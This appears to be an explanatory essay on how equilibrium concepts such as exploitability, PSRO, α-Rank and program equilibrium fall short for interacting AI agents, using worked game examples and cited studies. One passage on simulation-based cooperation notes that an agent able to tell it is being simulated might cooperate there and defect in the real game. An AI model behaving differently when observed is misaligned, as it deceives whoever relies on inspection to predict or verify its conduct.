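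Game theorists can handle uncertainty about players' goals by giving each player a probability distribution over the others' payoffs. Goals that change during the game are harder to handle. Reinforcement learning modifies an agent based on its behaviour, so what the agent does now may affect its goals later. Cai and colleagues model changing human values as a hidden state that evolves over time. One could model an agent's goals the same way, but then a best response is ambiguous, because it could be best for the agent's present goals or for the ones it will have after training. Treating the agent before and after training as two players would restore fixed payoffs, but it would turn a two-player game into one with three or more players.

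The usual reply is to estimate the payoffs by simulation, as PSRO and α-Rank do, and to repeat the simulation after further training. This requires no theory of how the agents reason. But a simulation records outcomes without showing how well they serve each agent's own goal. If the researchers score the results by the goal they intended, an agent competently pursuing a different goal will look like a weak player.

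Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, get around this by studying only zero-sum games. Their co-author Tuomas Sandholm also helped build Pluribus and Obscuro. They ask whether an AI can help defenders without also helping attackers if it can't tell which is asking. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places, and a defender and an attacker each search one. If both find it, they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender's average share rises to 3/4. If it tells both, they split the treasure, and the defender's share falls back to half.

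Mattsson and colleagues also proved a more general result for almost all zero-sum games written as a table of payoffs. If public advice always lets the defender work out an optimal policy, an attacker who is at least as capable can work out an optimal attack, because knowing one side's optimal policy makes the other's much easier to compute. They chose zero-sum games because helpfulness and harmfulness have precise definitions there, and they don't suggest that most real interactions are zero-sum. The proof therefore doesn't cover attackers who want something other than the defender's loss.

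### Is the list of actions complete?

Exploitability counts only deviations included in the model of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each throw a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If the real game has a fourth throw that beats the other three, the same policy has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

An agent that writes messages, runs code and uses websites has far more options than anyone can list, and the dangerous ones may be those its developers overlooked. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a mild example in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A model in which each customer either books one table or stays at home would not include this option.

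Omitting an action from the model can even change the kind of game being analyzed. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players with opposed interests may gain some common interest if one of them can give something up to benefit the other. An analysis that leaves out side payments could then produce a worst-case guarantee that doesn't apply.

PSRO offers a partial answer because its oracle can find policies that the researchers hadn't considered. But the oracle can only find policies that the simulator allows. For example, if a simulated negotiation includes no way to bribe the mediator, the oracle can't find a policy that uses bribery.

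### Do the players choose independently?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own policy. If the players are copies of one model, it may be impossible to change one player's policy without changing the others' policies too.

In the prisoner's dilemma used to illustrate α-Rank, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Exploitability at mutual cooperation is therefore 2, the amount either player would gain by defecting alone. But two copies of an agent that always make the same choice can't reach an outcome in which only one defects, so exploitability counts a gain that neither can get.

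This matters because, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, many agents will probably run on a few similar models. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate, since its own choice is evidence of what the other will do. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *s*, it compares

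$$3s \quad\text{for cooperating with}\quad s+5(1-s)\quad\text{for defecting.}$$

Cooperating is better if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The objection is that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

Even if the argument is sound, it is unclear how often it would apply. Shadarevian and colleagues found that the strongest language models almost always gave the same answer to the same prompt. But two copies in a negotiation usually have different prompts, because one is buying and the other is selling.

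Correlated equilibria relax the assumption of independence by letting players base their choices on a shared random signal. Joint PSRO searches for equilibria of this kind. Players can also reach a weaker form without a coordinator if each uses a learning method that drives its own regret towards zero. But this doesn't explain cooperation between copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player still decides alone whether to follow the signal, and a player assigned to cooperate would gain by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

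### What if agents can read each other's code?

Software agents can also make their choices depend on one another by inspecting each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium to analyse this. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and chooses an action on the player's behalf.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the original program defects against it, and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, with an exploitability of zero. Equilibrium analysis still works here, but it has to be applied to the choice of programs rather than the choice to cooperate or defect.

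This program is fragile because one extra space in the code would turn cooperation into defection. In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs.

Another approach is for a program to simulate the other player and copy its choice. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on forever. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, from 2018, is to have the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε and run the simulation the rest of the time. With ε = 0.1, the chain lasts for ten programs on average. The last one cooperates without looking, and each of the others copies the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects would earn an average of

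$$0.1\times5+0.9\times1=1.4,$$

which is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating.

The method assumes that the simulated program behaves as it would in the real game. An agent that could tell it was being simulated might cooperate in the simulation, then defect in the real game and get a payoff of 5. Simulating a language-model agent would also require its weights, instructions and memory, which a competitor may not want to share. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that many results on this kind of transparency and commitment are still theoretical.

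Agents that can read each other's code can still settle on an unfair outcome. Suppose A's program defects 60% of the time and B's always cooperates, but each always defects if the other player submits a different program. B averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and A averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other's program would then defect and leave them with at most 1. Programs can stabilise any combination of policies that gives both players more than 1, so letting agents read each other's code adds many new equilibria, some of them very unequal.

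### Do the other players play an equilibrium?

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a policy that belongs to one equilibrium can fail against an opponent whose policy belongs to another.

An experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* demonstrates this with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been fine-tuned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Either convention would have worked if both models had followed it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. The experimenters built in the conflict, so the failure rate doesn't show how often independently developed agents would clash.

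Agents can also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. The same report describes a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%. These models are now old, but all three populations faced the same dilemma, so a payoff table alone may not predict behaviour.

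One response is to train agents with a varied population of partners. In DeepMind's laser-tag experiments, this greatly reduced how much performance dropped with unfamiliar partners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also recommends diverse training partners, but notes that most research on this approach has used fairly simple games where players share a goal.

A population method may also fail to produce the kinds of partner that matter. Suppose PSRO starts with random play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best response is to defect every time. That policy gets all the weight in the meta-game, and nothing does better against it, so PSRO stops without ever adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Yet if there is always at least a two-thirds chance of another round, two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium, and each gets 3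 per round instead of the 1 that each gets when both defect.

Researchers could add tit-for-tat to the population by hand, or include agents from other developers. The meta-game would then have both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium, and the meta-solver would have to select one.

### Does one equilibrium stand out?

The stag hunt is the standard example of this choice. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give these payoffs, with the row player's first:

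| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag lowers their payoff from 0 to −1.2. Exploitability is therefore zero at both outcomes, as it is at the film-or-football equilibria, so it can't show whether the hunters are cooperating.

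Which outcome they reach depends on where they start. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player does so with a probability *p* that satisfies

$$p-1.2(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{so } p>\tfrac{6}{11}\approx55\%.$$

If two learners both start by hunting stag half of the time, stag pays −0.1 on average. They shift towards hare and end up with nothing. If they both start at 60%, stag pays 0.12 and they learn to hunt it together. (At exactly 6/11 there is a third equilibrium, but a small change in either direction sends the learners towards one of the other two.)

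A small change in goals can have the same effect. If training reduced the penalty for hunting stag alone from 1.2 to 0.8, the threshold would drop to about 44%, and learners who started at 50% would end up cooperating. Exploitability would be zero at both outcomes before and after the change.

α-Rank does distinguish between the outcomes, but it favours the worse one. Leaving mutual hare costs a player 1.2, while leaving mutual stag costs only 1, so the process tends to stay at hare for longer. With a separate population of 50 for each player and α = 0.1, mutual hare gets about 72% of the weight and mutual stag 27%. With α = 1, hare gets nearly all of it. This isn't a forecast for two agents that meet once and can talk first, because α-Rank models whole populations.

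Talking should help in the stag hunt. If one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, the other's best response is to hunt stag, which gives the first a reason to keep their word. Talk is less useful in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both have a reason to say they will go straight, whatever they intend. A driver who can make a binding commitment to go straight will get their way, but if both commit at once, they crash. Agents that can read each other's code could make such commitments, including incompatible ones.

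Theorists have also proposed principles for choosing an equilibrium, such as treating players in equivalent positions alike. This can lead to a worse outcome when the players have no shared signal. In the film-or-football game, the only equilibrium that treats the couple alike has them randomise separately, which is worse for both than going to either event together. Bargaining theory offers other rules for dividing the gains from cooperation, but separate developers would have to adopt compatible rules. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that it is contentious whether there is always a "right" equilibrium, and even whether "selecting" an equilibrium is a good description of what interacting agents do.
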